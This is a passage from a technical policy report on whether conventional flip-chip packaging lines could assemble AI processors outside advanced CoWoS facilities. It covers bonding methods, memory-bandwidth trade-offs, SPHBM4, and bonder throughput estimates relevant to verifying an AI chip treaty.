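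Mass reflow can apparently join a very large die to an organic substrate, but the yield seems to depend heavily on the quality of the substrate and on how much practice the line's staff have had. A company making AI processors in secret could tolerate a lower yield than a commercial company could, but each failure would waste an untracked die, which is likely to be harder to get than time on a bonder.

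### Underfill, heat and fatigue

Underfill takes much longer to fill the gap under a large die. In the standard model of a liquid creeping between two plates, the time grows with the square of the distance and shrinks as the gap widens. With the same gap and epoxy, underfill would need almost seven times as long to cross 26 mm as to cross 10 mm. *Solder Bumping for Flip Chip* notes that the size of the filler particles in the epoxy and any leftover flux also affect the flow. A line can deal with slow filling by adding dispensers or letting packages wait longer. Air bubbles (voids) are a worse problem because they leave joints unsupported.

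In *Extremely Large 3.5D Heterogeneous Integration for the Next-Generation Packaging Technology*, Lee, Nam and colleagues at Samsung reported in 2023 that voids formed in the epoxy of a test package. The package had processors, smaller dies and twelve HBM stacks side by side, 60 µm apart. Epoxy flowed into the slots between the dies as well as underneath them, and the uneven flow trapped air. They changed the dispensing pattern to shorten the flow, then put the package under vacuum to remove the remaining bubbles before the epoxy hardened. They concluded that the vacuum step was essential for a package with many dies. A single large die has no slots, so the epoxy can advance in a fairly even front, which makes it much easier to fill with an ordinary dispenser.

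Heat is less of an obstacle than the power draw of AI processors might suggest. The best heat-conducting layers between the die and the lid are metal. In Chip Scale Review's *Winter 2026* issue, AMD engineers in Singapore discuss how to inspect indium layers in lidded microprocessors, so metal layers are not unique to AI accelerators.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC experiment that measured how much heat a large package can shed. TSMC built a dummy package with heaters covering roughly half of an interposer 3.3 times the size of a scanner field, an area equal to about 1.65 full-size dies. With a lid, a cold plate and water at 40 °C flowing at one to two liters a minute, the package could shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts, or more than a kilowatt per full-size die. Without the lid, it could shed 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts. In both versions, increasing the flow beyond four liters a minute didn't help,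 because the conductive layer then limited heat removal.

For comparison, an H100 draws up to 700 watts. A conventional lid would therefore be good enough for a single large die with liquid cooling, though air cooling would allow less power.

Over months and years, the main danger to the package is fatigue in the solder from repeated heating and cooling. Ignoring underfill, the strain on a joint is roughly

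strain = difference in expansion × temperature change × distance from center ÷ height of joint.

With a temperature change of 60 degrees and joints 70 µm high, the strain at the corner of a full-size die would be about 24 percent, compared with 8 percent for a die 10 mm square. Solder would crack quickly under repeated strains of that size. Underfill glues the die to the substrate over its whole area, so the two bend together instead of sliding past each other. Good underfill therefore matters more for a large die than for a small one.

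Lee and colleagues cycled 30 of their packages between −40 and 125 °C. None had failed after 700 cycles. After 1,000 cycles, 27 had cracks in the underfill, though the cracks hadn't reached the solder joints and the packages still passed their electrical tests. The cracks formed where three dies met, a weak point that a single-die package doesn't have. The test is also harsher than use in a data center, where processors that run day and night go through few large temperature swings.

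### Molding presses and the two kinds of line

A molding press is of little use for large processor packages, because most have liquid underfill and a lid, which also helps hold the substrate flat. Amkor's *Novel Molded FCBGA Package Platform For Highly Reliable Automotive Applications* reports that molded FC-BGA packages warped less and were more reliable than conventional ones, so a press could help a firm struggling with warpage. But a firm could still package large processors without a press, and owning many presses would not show that it had the other equipment it needed.

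Molding, by contrast, is central to phone packages, which is one reason an FC-CSP line is a poor starting point for AI processors. Another is that an FC-CSP line handles many small units together on a strip, whereas Amkor builds its FC-BGA packages on individual substrates. The substrates travel through the line in trays called boats, and each gets its own underfill, lid and solder balls.

To convert an FC-CSP line, a firm would first have to check its bonders. If they resembled Besi's hS, a large die wouldn't fit, and the firm would need different machines. It could keep Besi's advX, which accepts both strips and single substrates in boats, but would need new nozzles and other tooling. The firm would then need boats, underfill dispensers, a lid-attach machine, a ball mounter for large substrates, and test equipment with the right sockets. None of this equipment is unusual, but adding it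 amounts to building the second half of an FC-BGA line. The firm would also have to adjust its ovens, because a thick substrate heats more slowly than a thin strip, and its presses and saws would sit unused.

An FC-BGA line that already packages server processors or network chips has nearly all of this equipment. Amkor's *Flip Chip BGA (FCBGA)* (2020) was already offering packages with several dies, memory mounted on the top side, a choice of lid materials, and burn-in. Amkor had qualified the package for dies made on a 7-nanometer process and was working on 5-nanometer ones. (Nvidia's H100, which came out two years later, uses a 5-nanometer-class process.)

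Physically switching the Katalyst from one product to another takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Clauberg's article in Chip Scale Review (2020), and the machine can hold tools for five products at once. Finding settings that give a good yield on an unfamiliar large die would take much longer, but an FC-BGA plant does this kind of work for every new customer.

### Where mass reflow gives way to thermocompression

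Perfecto assigns mass reflow to solder bumps more than about 110 µm apart, either mass reflow or thermocompression to copper pillars 55 to 100 µm apart, and thermocompression without flux to the smallest pillars, 15 to 40 µm apart. This is more graduated than a rule that treats mass reflow as ordinary packaging and thermocompression as AI packaging.

In a Samsung experiment, Lee and colleagues used a flip-chip bonder to place dies on a silicon interposer, then joined them by solder reflow, without thermocompression. Attaching dies to a silicon interposer is the step that defines a CoWoS-type package. The processor dies measured 25 by 19 mm and each had at least 170,000 bumps at a pitch of 40 µm. Cross-sections showed sound joints.

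The arithmetic above suggests why it worked. Both parts were silicon, so they expanded together and the pads stayed under the bumps. The solder could correct a placement error of a few micrometers. The same die at the same pitch would probably have failed on an organic substrate.

Lee and colleagues don't identify the bonder or give a production yield, and their dies were test chips with simple circuits for checking connections. Most of the difficulty also lay in steps that an ordinary line doesn't have. Samsung had to make the interposer, thin it to 110 µm, and move it between two glass carriers to keep it from breaking. So a plant packaging console chips couldn't necessarily make copies of top AI accelerators, but the result does mean that its bonder isn't the obstacle.

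Equipment makers' statements suggest this overlap extends to commercial production. ASMPT's *Announcement Of 2026 Unaudited Interim Results* (2026) reports strong growth in revenue from its high-precision flip-chip bonders and lists "2.5D AI package" as one of their uses. A 2.5D package has dies side by side on an interposer or something similar. Besi's orders in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled from a year earlier. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Asian subcontractors buying for 2.5D data-center products, but it doesn't separate flip-chip bonders from other machines.

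HBM is also an exception to the simple rule. Eitan's white paper for ASMPT, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, notes that manufacturers make HBM in high volume by two methods, one based on thermocompression and the other on mass reflow followed by molding.

Thermocompression has also been used in ordinary consumer products. Perfecto's earliest example of the method with fine pillars is a Sony chip for the PlayStation, from around 2010, which joined logic to memory at a pitch of 60 µm. Cost need not rule out such uses. A model in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* put the cost of a package at $17.67 with thermocompression and $17.64 with mass reflow, as long as the bonder handled 1,000 dies an hour. Kulicke & Soffa had a commercial interest in this result because it sold thermocompression bonders, but the reasoning is sound, since a slow machine adds little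 to the total when the die and substrate cost far more than the bonding.

Thermocompression is still necessary, or close to it, in two situations, the first of which is very fine pitch. In Chip Scale Review's winter 2026 issue, Krutikesh Sahoo and Subramanian Iyer of UCLA call mass reflow "the workhorse of the industry for 30 years" but say it starts to reach its physical limits at a pitch of about 40 µm. Below that, solder is more likely to bridge neighboring bumps. Each joint also contains so little solder that its size is hard to control, and much of the solder forms brittle compounds with the copper.

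Flux becomes a problem at about the same scale, because washing can't easily remove it from such narrow gaps, and the residue causes voids in the underfill. I-Connect007 describes a Kulicke & Soffa system that needs no flux because it cleans the metal inside the bonder. The system has worked at pitches down to about 12 µm.

Solder still limits thermocompression, though. Ahmad and colleagues report that at ECTC 2026, Intel presented a version of its EMIB packaging that it had validated at a pitch of about 36 µm and was testing at 25 µm. They expect short circuits and missed connections to become much more common below 25 µm, whatever the density of the wiring. Sahoo and Iyer's solution is to press copper directly onto copper, without solder.

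The other situation is a very large assembly. Top AI accelerators now combine several dies into a "compound die", which the assembler has to mount on an organic substrate as a single piece. An ASMPT article in Chip Scale Review (2023) argues that mass reflow "becomes impossible" when the piece and its substrate are extra large and the pitch is shrinking. ASMPT sells the alternative to mass reflow, and a Samsung experiment from the same year is a counterexample. In that experiment, Lee and colleagues used reflow to mount an interposer four times the size of a scanner field on an organic substrate, and found no open or shorted joints in the samples they examined. They had to match the warpage of the two parts closely. In the range where the solder was setting, the difference in warpage stayed between 30 and 64 µm, which left little margin because the finished joints were 67 µm high on average.

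Buyers seem to agree with ASMPT, at least for volume production. In July 2026, OSATs ordered more than 50 of its thermocompression tools for mounting larger compound dies on substrates, which ASMPT (2026) says are for "cutting-edge AI computing chips". ASMPT (2025) reports a similar order for 19 tools in December 2025, from an OSAT working with the leading foundry for AI chips. These orders are for assemblies bigger than any single die, so they don't suggest that a processor made from one full-size die, on an ordinary substrate at 130 µm, needs thermocompression.

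Research is also blurring the distinction between thermocompression bonders and flip-chip bonders. In Sahoo and Iyer's process, a precise bonder tacks each die in place with gentle heat in under ten seconds, and a furnace then finishes all the bonds on the wafer at once. This is thermocompression organized like mass reflow, where dies are placed quickly and then heated in bulk. They used Kulicke & Soffa's APAMA, which the manufacturer sells as a thermocompression bonder. Sahoo and Iyer call it a flip-chip bonder, which is also accurate because it picks up a die, flips it and places it face down.

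## Which AI processors can be packaged on such a line, and how much performance is lost?

Nvidia already sells an AI processor that an ordinary FC-BGA line could package, in its RTX PRO 6000 card for workstations and servers. The processor is a single large die in a conventional flip-chip package, with memory chips on the circuit board around it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM* lists the die at 750 square millimeters, about seven-eighths the area of a full-size die, so only bonders that take large dies could place it. The card does 16-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, so about 32 cards would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

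The H100 is an old processor by now, though, and arithmetic is the part of performance that ordinary packaging affects least.

### What the processor gives up

A processor in lower-grade packaging mainly loses memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the die. It usually also loses some memory capacity and the fastest links between dies.

Bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-center processor, has eight stacks of HBM4, the current generation of HBM. Each stack has 2,048 data lines, for a total of 16,384. SemiAnalysis gives their speed as 10.8 billion transfers a second, which works out to 22 terabytes a second (TB/s). An ordinary organic substrate has no room for so many lines. The RTX PRO 6000 has 512 lines, one thirty-second as many as Rubin. Each runs at 28 billion transfers a second, more than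 twice as fast as Rubin's, for a total of 1.8 TB/s.

The loss of memory capacity depends on the type of memory. Rubin has 288 GB of HBM, while the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR7, the fast memory used in graphics cards, which has to sit close to the processor. LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, is slower per data line but cheaper and easier to install in large amounts, so a card with LPDDR can hold more memory than Rubin does.

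Losing the interposer mainly threatens the links inside the package. Blackwell Ultra, the generation before Rubin, consists of two dies that exchange 10 TB/s and work as one processor, according to slides that Nvidia (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference. Dies can also exchange data across an organic substrate, as they do in AMD's server processors, but at much lower rates. A designer without an interposer would therefore probably keep to one die per package. Links between packages are less at risk, because they run through the organic substrate even in the best processors. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, which has no interposer, has 2.5 TB/s of links to other chips, compared with 1.8 TB/s for Blackwell Ultra.

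Arithmetic speed depends mostly on the die and its power supply. The best evidence is the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025 with one die, GDDR7 memory and an ordinary package without an interposer. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) gives its speed as 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations a second) on four-bit numbers, compared with 33.3 petaflops, or about 17 per die, for the two-die Rubin, which uses an advanced package. Nvidia probably got the extra speed per die by leaving out circuits for higher-precision numbers, so the CPX die wasn't better at everything.

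The RTX PRO 6000 is much slower than that because its die was also designed for graphics. Patel and colleagues estimate that graphics-derived chips of its generation run at 20 percent of the speed of the B200, their HBM counterpart, while the CPX runs at 60 percent of the speed of Rubin. Most of the gap in arithmetic speed between Nvidia's cards and its top accelerators therefore comes from the choice of what to put on the die. An organization that designed a die for an ordinary package could close much of that gap if it had access to a good enough fab.

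### Processors without an interposer

The RTX PRO 6000 is the clearest example on the market. Nvidia has also used the design for a cheaper product. In 2025, TrendForce cited a Reuters report that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China based on a variant, the RTX Pro 6000D, with GDDR7 and without CoWoS. Reuters expected it to sell for $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20, the HBM processor Nvidia had been selling there. China's internet regulator then reportedly barred ByteDance, Alibaba and other major firms from buying the 6000D, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D*.

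The Rubin CPX would have been a far stronger example. Patel and colleagues describe it as a single die "on a conventional flip chip BGA package" and calculated that its memory would cost a fifth as much as Rubin's. But Nvidia seems to have dropped this version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted in March that it was missing from the company's presentation. Later that year, 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* reported that, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, Nvidia had revived the project with 168 GB of HBM4, for production in early 2027.

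The original CPX is still good evidence that such a processor is feasible, since Nvidia got far enough to publish its specifications and show racks built around it. The change to HBM suggests that the savings were less attractive than they looked, even for a chip meant for work that needs the least memory bandwidth. Memory capacity may have been part of the reason for the change. Kuo pointed out that eight of the new chips would together hold 1.34 TB, enough for most long prompts.

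Groq, a startup whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion, avoids external memory almost entirely. The Groq 3 chip keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor die. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip and 150 TB/s of bandwidth, and says the chip is in full production. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, report that the chip is a single die of nearly full size and that "advanced packaging isn't required". Samsung makes the die, so Nvidia can sell these chips without using its scarce supply of HBM or TSMC wafers. The next major version, the LP40, moves to TSMC and a form of CoWoS.

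The first Groq chip is in some ways more relevant to a treaty, because inspectors who watched only the most advanced fabs and the CoWoS lines would have missed both its fabrication and its packaging. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14-nanometer process that was already old in 2020. It had 230 megabytes of SRAM and could do 750 trillion operations a second on eight-bit integers, more than a third of an H100's rate. Groq advertised that the whole chip could be made and packaged in the United States.

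Two other processors use LPDDR, the type of memory used in phones. Qualcomm (2025) announced one of them, the AI200, for running AI models rather than training them, with 768 GB of LPDDR per card. Qualcomm's product page, *AI200*, lists 56 cards and 0.414 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth per rack. That is 7.4 TB/s per card, almost as much as Blackwell Ultra. At typical LPDDR5X speeds, this bandwidth would take about 6,000 data lines, which are hard to fit around one die, so each card probably carries several processors. The page doesn't give the number of processors or their arithmetic speed. It doesn't describe the package either, but LPDDR doesn't require an interposer.

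Intel's Crescent Island is an air-cooled, 350-watt card with 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and it supports designs with up to 480 GB (TechSpot, 2026). Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026 and launch it fully in 2027 (TweakTown, *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X*, 2026). HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores* noted that the company had given no figures for arithmetic performance or bandwidth. Judging by its type of memory, the card probably uses a conventional package too. Tenstorrent, a smaller company, sells AI accelerators with graphics memory.

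| Processor | Memory | Package | Arithmetic (petaflops, four-bit) | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | Advanced | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | HBM3e | Advanced | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | Conventional | 2 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (2025 design) | GDDR7 | Conventional | 20 | 128 GB | 2 TB/s |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | SRAM on the die | Conventional | 1.2 (eight-bit) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s |
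| Qualcomm AI200 (whole card) | LPDDR5X | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 768 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 160 to 480 GB | Not disclosed |

Nvidia advertises 4,000 trillion operations a second for the RTX PRO 6000, but says in a footnote that this is a theoretical rate using sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. The table gives the ordinary rate, which is half as high. For Rubin, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists 50 petaflops for running models and 35 for training. SemiAnalysis describes the 50 as an "effective" figure, so 35 is the fairer comparison. Rubin's bandwidth may also turn out lower than 22 TB/s, since Schilling reports in *Für Vera Rubin* that Nvidia relaxed its speed requirements for the memory and the links.

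### Why generating text is slow

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, from memory. It does only a couple of operations on each weight, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. The shortest possible time per token is then roughly

time per token = data read ÷ memory bandwidth.

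If a model must read 70 GB of weights for each token, the RTX PRO 6000, at 1.8 TB/s, needs 39 milliseconds per token, so one user gets at most 26 tokens a second. The server version of the card has slightly slower memory, 1.6 TB/s according to Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, and would take 44 milliseconds. Blackwell Ultra, at 8 TB/s, needs 9 milliseconds and can produce about 114 tokens a second. Rubin would take just over 3 milliseconds.

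The RTX PRO 6000 spends 39 milliseconds on each token for a single user, and almost none of that time goes to arithmetic. If the weights are four-bit numbers, 70 GB holds 140 billion of them, and a token takes about 280 billion operations. The processor could do those in 0.14 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators use the idle time by serving many users together, because a processor that has read a weight can apply it to everyone's next token. Lower memory capacity limits how many users can be served this way, because each conversation needs its own store of intermediate results, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. If each cache takes 2 GB, the RTX PRO 6000 can hold 13 conversations in the 26 GB left after loading the weights, while Blackwell Ultra can hold 109 in its remaining 218 GB.

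At each step, both processors have to read the weights and all the caches, so each reads its whole memory. This takes 54 milliseconds on the RTX card, which produces about 240 tokens a second in total, and 36 milliseconds on Blackwell Ultra, which produces about 3,000. Blackwell Ultra has 4.5 times the bandwidth but more than 12 times the output.

Pooling cards recovers most of the difference. Four RTX PRO 6000 cards sharing one copy of the model have 314 GB left for caches, enough for 157 conversations, and could produce about 2,900 tokens a second. Four pooled cards can therefore do nearly the same job as one Blackwell Ultra, whereas it would take 12 or 13 cards working separately. The estimate for pooled cards assumes that exchanging data between them takes no time, though in practice it would take some. Each user would still wait 54 milliseconds for a token.

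Many current models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a model that reads 70 GB per token may take up several times that much memory. It wouldn't fit on one RTX PRO 6000, but an AI200 card could hold it easily. This is presumably why Qualcomm and Intel chose cheap, plentiful memory.

Software can reduce the dependence on bandwidth through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each reading of the weights can then yield several tokens. HotHardware reports that Intel recommends this for Crescent Island because it shifts the limit from bandwidth to arithmetic. According to Patel and colleagues' 2026 article, the usual gain is 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. Processors with HBM also benefit, so the method makes weak processors more useful but does little to close the gap.

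### Why prompts and training suffer less

Before a model generates any output, it processes the user's prompt in a phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the processor can read each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

With the same 70 GB model and a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the RTX PRO 6000 still needs 39 milliseconds to read the weights, but the arithmetic now takes 1.4 seconds. Doubling the bandwidth would hardly help. Blackwell Ultra would need about 0.19 seconds for the arithmetic, and is faster here only because it does more operations per second. (Real processors fall well short of these peak rates, and long prompts require some extra work.)

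The changeover comes when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In this example, that happens at about 280 tokens per pass for the RTX PRO 6000, 470 for Blackwell Ultra and 2,500 for the original Rubin CPX. The RTX card has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than Blackwell Ultra, but it is slow at both arithmetic and reading memory, so better memory would still leave it a slow processor. The CPX had so much arithmetic speed relative to its bandwidth that it made sense only for long prompts. Patel and colleagues argue that HBM is largely wasted on prefill, the processing of prompts, and Nvidia intended CPX chips to do that step before ordinary Rubins wrote the answers.

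Like prefill, training reuses each weight many times, because the processor runs large batches of text through the model, often millions of tokens per update across the whole cluster. The speed of its big matrix multiplications therefore depends mainly on how fast the processor does arithmetic.

But Patel and colleagues also write that memory bandwidth has been the main limit on both inference (running a finished model) and training, and that HBM is "extremely valuable" for both. Training needs bandwidth partly because it includes many steps with little arithmetic per byte, such as normalizing intermediate results and updating the weights. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates long answers that are then scored, and generating them takes as much bandwidth as any other text generation. Training on lower-grade processors should therefore lose less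 performance than text generation but more than prefill, and the loss will be larger for training methods that rely on generated text.

Memory capacity is a bigger problem in training than in prefill. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its gradient and some running averages. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 1.1 TB before counting intermediate results, which would take 12 RTX PRO 6000 cards or four Blackwell Ultras.

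### The cost of using many weaker chips

An organization that could get only lower-grade processors would need more of them. Matching one Blackwell Ultra would take three RTX PRO 6000 cards for memory capacity, four to five for memory bandwidth, and seven to eight for arithmetic throughput. Matching one Rubin would take 3, 12 and about 18 cards, respectively.

RTX PRO 6000 cards communicate over PCIe Gen 5, the standard connection for cards in a computer, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Nvidia says the total bandwidth between eight of these cards in a server is up to 800 GB/s, or 100 GB/s per card. Blackwell Ultra's links are 18 times as fast as that per-card figure, and Rubin's, at 3.6 TB/s, are 36 times as fast.

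How much this hurts performance depends on the work. Suppose a cluster trains the 70-billion-weight model with the weights spread over all its cards. In a standard arrangement, each card receives the full set of weights twice and passes on a full set of corrections once per update. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 420 GB, which takes 8.4 seconds at 50 GB/s in each direction. A card working at a realistic 200 trillion operations a second needs about 2 milliseconds of arithmetic per token. If it processes 4,000 tokens per update, the arithmetic also takes 8.4 seconds, and a well-written program can transfer the data while the card computes.

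A cluster of 1,000 cards would then process 4 million tokens per update, which is within the usual range for large models. Slow links are therefore tolerable for training at this scale. They would slow training more in a larger cluster, because each card's share of the batch would shrink while the amount of data to exchange stayed the same. Alternatively, different layers of the model can be put on different cards, so that only intermediate results travel between them. Patel and colleagues considered this "more than feasible" for the CPX, which also relied on PCIe.

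The Groq approach has the opposite problem, with fast links but very little memory. Holding 70 GB of weights takes at least 140 chips, whereas one RTX PRO 6000 can hold them all. Nvidia's full rack has 256 chips but only 128 GB of SRAM. Each chip has 90 high-speed lanes to its neighbors, and Patel and colleagues (2026) count 8,160 pairs of wires in the backplane joining a rack's trays. They judge a system made only of these chips too expensive for serving large numbers of users, though very fast for a few. Nvidia sells the chips as a supplement to Rubin, but a group without any HBM processors would have to use them for everything.

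Power use is another drawback, although it has more to do with the die than with the package. An RTX PRO 6000 draws 600 watts, so matching the arithmetic of one Rubin would take over 10 kilowatts, while 李 gives Rubin's maximum as 2.3 kilowatts. But according to Patel and colleagues, the CPX would have done 20 petaflops on about 880 watts, including its memory. On paper, that is more arithmetic per watt than Rubin, though they doubted that the CPX could sustain its peak speed at that power. Still, a new die designed for AI in an ordinary package need not be especially inefficient.

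Higher power use makes a hidden cluster easier to find. If each RTX PRO 6000 card performs like half an H100, 20,000 cards would match the 10,000 H100s that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually detect. The cards would draw 12 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, before cooling and other equipment. The extra power would help inspectors modestly, but a careful operator could avoid most of it by using the 300-watt version of the card, which is somewhat slower.

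### SPHBM4

A new memory standard could soon let designers put HBM-class memory on an ordinary substrate. In mid-2026, JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, published JESD330-4, which defines Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory (SPHBM4). SPHBM4 uses the same memory dies as HBM4 but puts them on a different base die, the die at the bottom of the stack that communicates with the processor.

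An SPHBM4 stack has 512 data signals, compared with 2,048 for HBM4. Its base die takes four slow signals from the memory and sends them one after another over one line at four times the speed, so the total data rate stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives the permitted range as 22.4 to 46 billion transfers a second per line. At 32 billion transfers, one stack delivers 512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, the same as an HBM4 stack at its standard speed of 8 billion transfers a second per line.

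With a quarter as many signals, the bumps can be farther apart. The standard supports bump pitches above 90 µm, the minimum that Perfecto gives for an organic laminate. Each stack can hold up to 64 GB and sit up to 20 mm from the processor. JEDEC expects this longer reach to make room for more stacks.

Four SPHBM4 stacks at 32 billion transfers per second would provide 8.2 TB/s, slightly more than Blackwell Ultra, and up to 256 GB of memory. In the 70 GB example, each token would again take about 9 milliseconds, now on an organic substrate. Eight stacks at the maximum speed would provide 23.6 TB/s, more than Rubin. Tom's Hardware doesn't expect the first products to reach that speed, and expects HBM4 and its successors to stay ahead. The extra conversion also adds a few nanoseconds of delay, and nobody yet knows whether SPHBM4 will use more or less power than HBM4.

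If SPHBM4 works as intended, a processor packaged without an interposer would lose little bandwidth and no memory capacity, so "lower-grade" would be a poor description of it. It would still lack the very fast links that let several dies work as one. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* notes that designers might keep the processor on a silicon bridge to provide those links, while mounting the memory directly on the organic substrate. But even a single full-size die with several SPHBM4 stacks would be a serious AI processor, and an inspector couldn't dismiss it just because it wasn't packaged on a CoWoS line.

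No SPHBM4 products appear to exist yet. According to Tom's Hardware, neither the memory makers nor any processor designer had given details of an implementation when the standard came out. The base die is the hard part, because making 46 billion transfers a second over each line requires sophisticated circuits and error correction. The processor also needs matching circuits, so chipmakers can't simply attach SPHBM4 to a die designed for HBM4 or GDDR7.

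The memory stacks will still need specialized bonding. Each contains 4 to 16 dies connected by through-silicon vias, which are tiny vertical wires through the silicon. Memory makers have to thin the dies, align them and join them with connections much finer than those on the bottom of the stack. They do this before shipping the stack, using the thermocompression or mass-reflow-and-molding processes that Eitan described. The assembly house receives a finished stack with coarse bumps and only has to mount it next to the processor.

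SPHBM4 would therefore make the packaging of AI processors harder to control without making the memory easier to get. Tom's Hardware reports that only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can make HBM4 dies, and that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, can barely make HBM2E, which is several generations older. It suggests that Chinese designers could benefit greatly if a local company caught up, because Chinese assembly houses are better equipped for organic substrates than for interposers. Until then, anyone building these processors would need stacks from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. A stockpile of ordinary HBM4 would help little, because each stack already has the ordinary base die bonded into it.

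## How many machines and how much time would a converted line need?

One flip-chip bonder could probably place enough dies for a million simple AI processors in a year. Testing those processors would take many more machines, and getting the substrates might take longer than converting the line. Assembly companies publish few figures for the steps after bonding, so any estimate for the whole line relies heavily on guesses.

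### Placing the dies

Besi rates its advX, which can take a full-size die, at up to 10,000 placements an hour, but adds that the speed depends on the application and gives no rate for large dies. A cautious assumption is 200 to 1,000 an hour, or one die every 4 to 18 seconds. If the machine runs for 70 percent of the year, which leaves time for repairs, setup and waiting for materials, then it makes

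200 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 1.2 million placements a year at the slow rate, and

1,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 6.1 million at the fast one.

A package with one die needs one placement, so even at the slow rate, one machine could make a million such packages a year with nearly a fifth of its running time to spare. A package with a processor and eight memory stacks needs nine placements, so making a million a year would take two to eight machines. This larger package is still hypothetical on an ordinary substrate because it would depend on SPHBM4.

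The slow rate is probably too pessimistic. Even thermocompression bonders were reaching 900 to 1,100 dies an hour in 2016, according to *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*, so 18 seconds per die should be plenty for mass reflow, even with a large die. But an operator with very few dies might go even slower and inspect each one. At 50 dies an hour, a million single-die packages would take four machines.

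Yield, the share of packages that work, matters more than speed. If only half work, the line has to start two million packages to get a million working ones.

| Dies placed an hour | Share of year running | Yield | Working single-die packages per machine | Machines for a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 100% | 6.1 million | 1 |
| 200 | 70% | 100% | 1.2 million | 1 |
| 200 | 70% | 80% | 980,000 | 2 |
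| 200 | 70% | 50% | 610,000 | 2 |
| 200 | 40% | 50% | 350,000 | 3 |
| 200 | 40% | 20% | 140,000 | 8 |

The last row describes a very bad factory, and it still needs only eight bonders, out of perhaps 300 to 900 on the world's FC-BGA lines. An operator with poor yields would run out of dies long before it ran out of bonders. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 full-size dies, so a million dies take about 17,000 wafers, even if the fab makes no bad ones. At a yield of 20 percent, the factory would use five million dies, or 83,000 wafers.

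Yield is lower for packages with many parts. Suppose one bad joint ruins the package and each of nine placements succeeds 95 percent of the time. Then only 0.95⁹, or 63 percent, of the packages work. Making a million good packages would take 3 to 12 bonders, and the failures would waste nearly 600,000 processors and 4.7 million memory stacks. At 99 percent per placement, the yield is 91 percent and the number of bonders is almost the same as in the ideal case.

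Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Placing that many single dies in one year would take 4 to 17 bonders, before any losses. If each package also held eight memory stacks, the work would take 30 to 150 bonders.

This comparison overstates the converted line's contribution, since nearly all the chips in the count are probably faster than anything in lower-grade packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes related sales data that cover accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The 20.2 million chips also accumulated over several years. A July 2026 New York Times article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the total at about 20 million and forecast that it would double roughly every nine months. At that pace, companies would add about 30 million chips in the following year. A million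 lower-grade processors would be about 3 percent of that by number, and less by performance.

For a treaty, it makes more sense to compare the line's output with the number of chips that inspectors can't account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. One bonder could produce that many processors in a year.

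A violation might need far fewer processors. About 20,000 processors like Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 would fill a data center that satellites can usually spot, and a bonder placing 200 an hour would finish them in 100 hours. It would take less than ten minutes to place 32, which is enough to reach the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For quantities like these, preparing the line would take nearly all the time.

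### The rest of the line

To make a million packages in a year while running 70 percent of the time, a line has to finish 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The equipment at each step then has to hold

163 packages an hour × hours each package spends there.

A two-hour step has to hold 326 packages at once, so slow steps can need a lot of equipment even if they are technically simple. The times in the table are rough assumptions about a large single-die package, and the last column assumes that every package works.

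| Step | Assumed time or speed | Equipment for a million packages a year |
|---|---|---|
| Die placement | 200 to 1,000 an hour per bonder | 1 bonder |
| Reflow, for the die and then the solder balls | 800 packages an hour per oven | 1 oven, or 2 for convenience |
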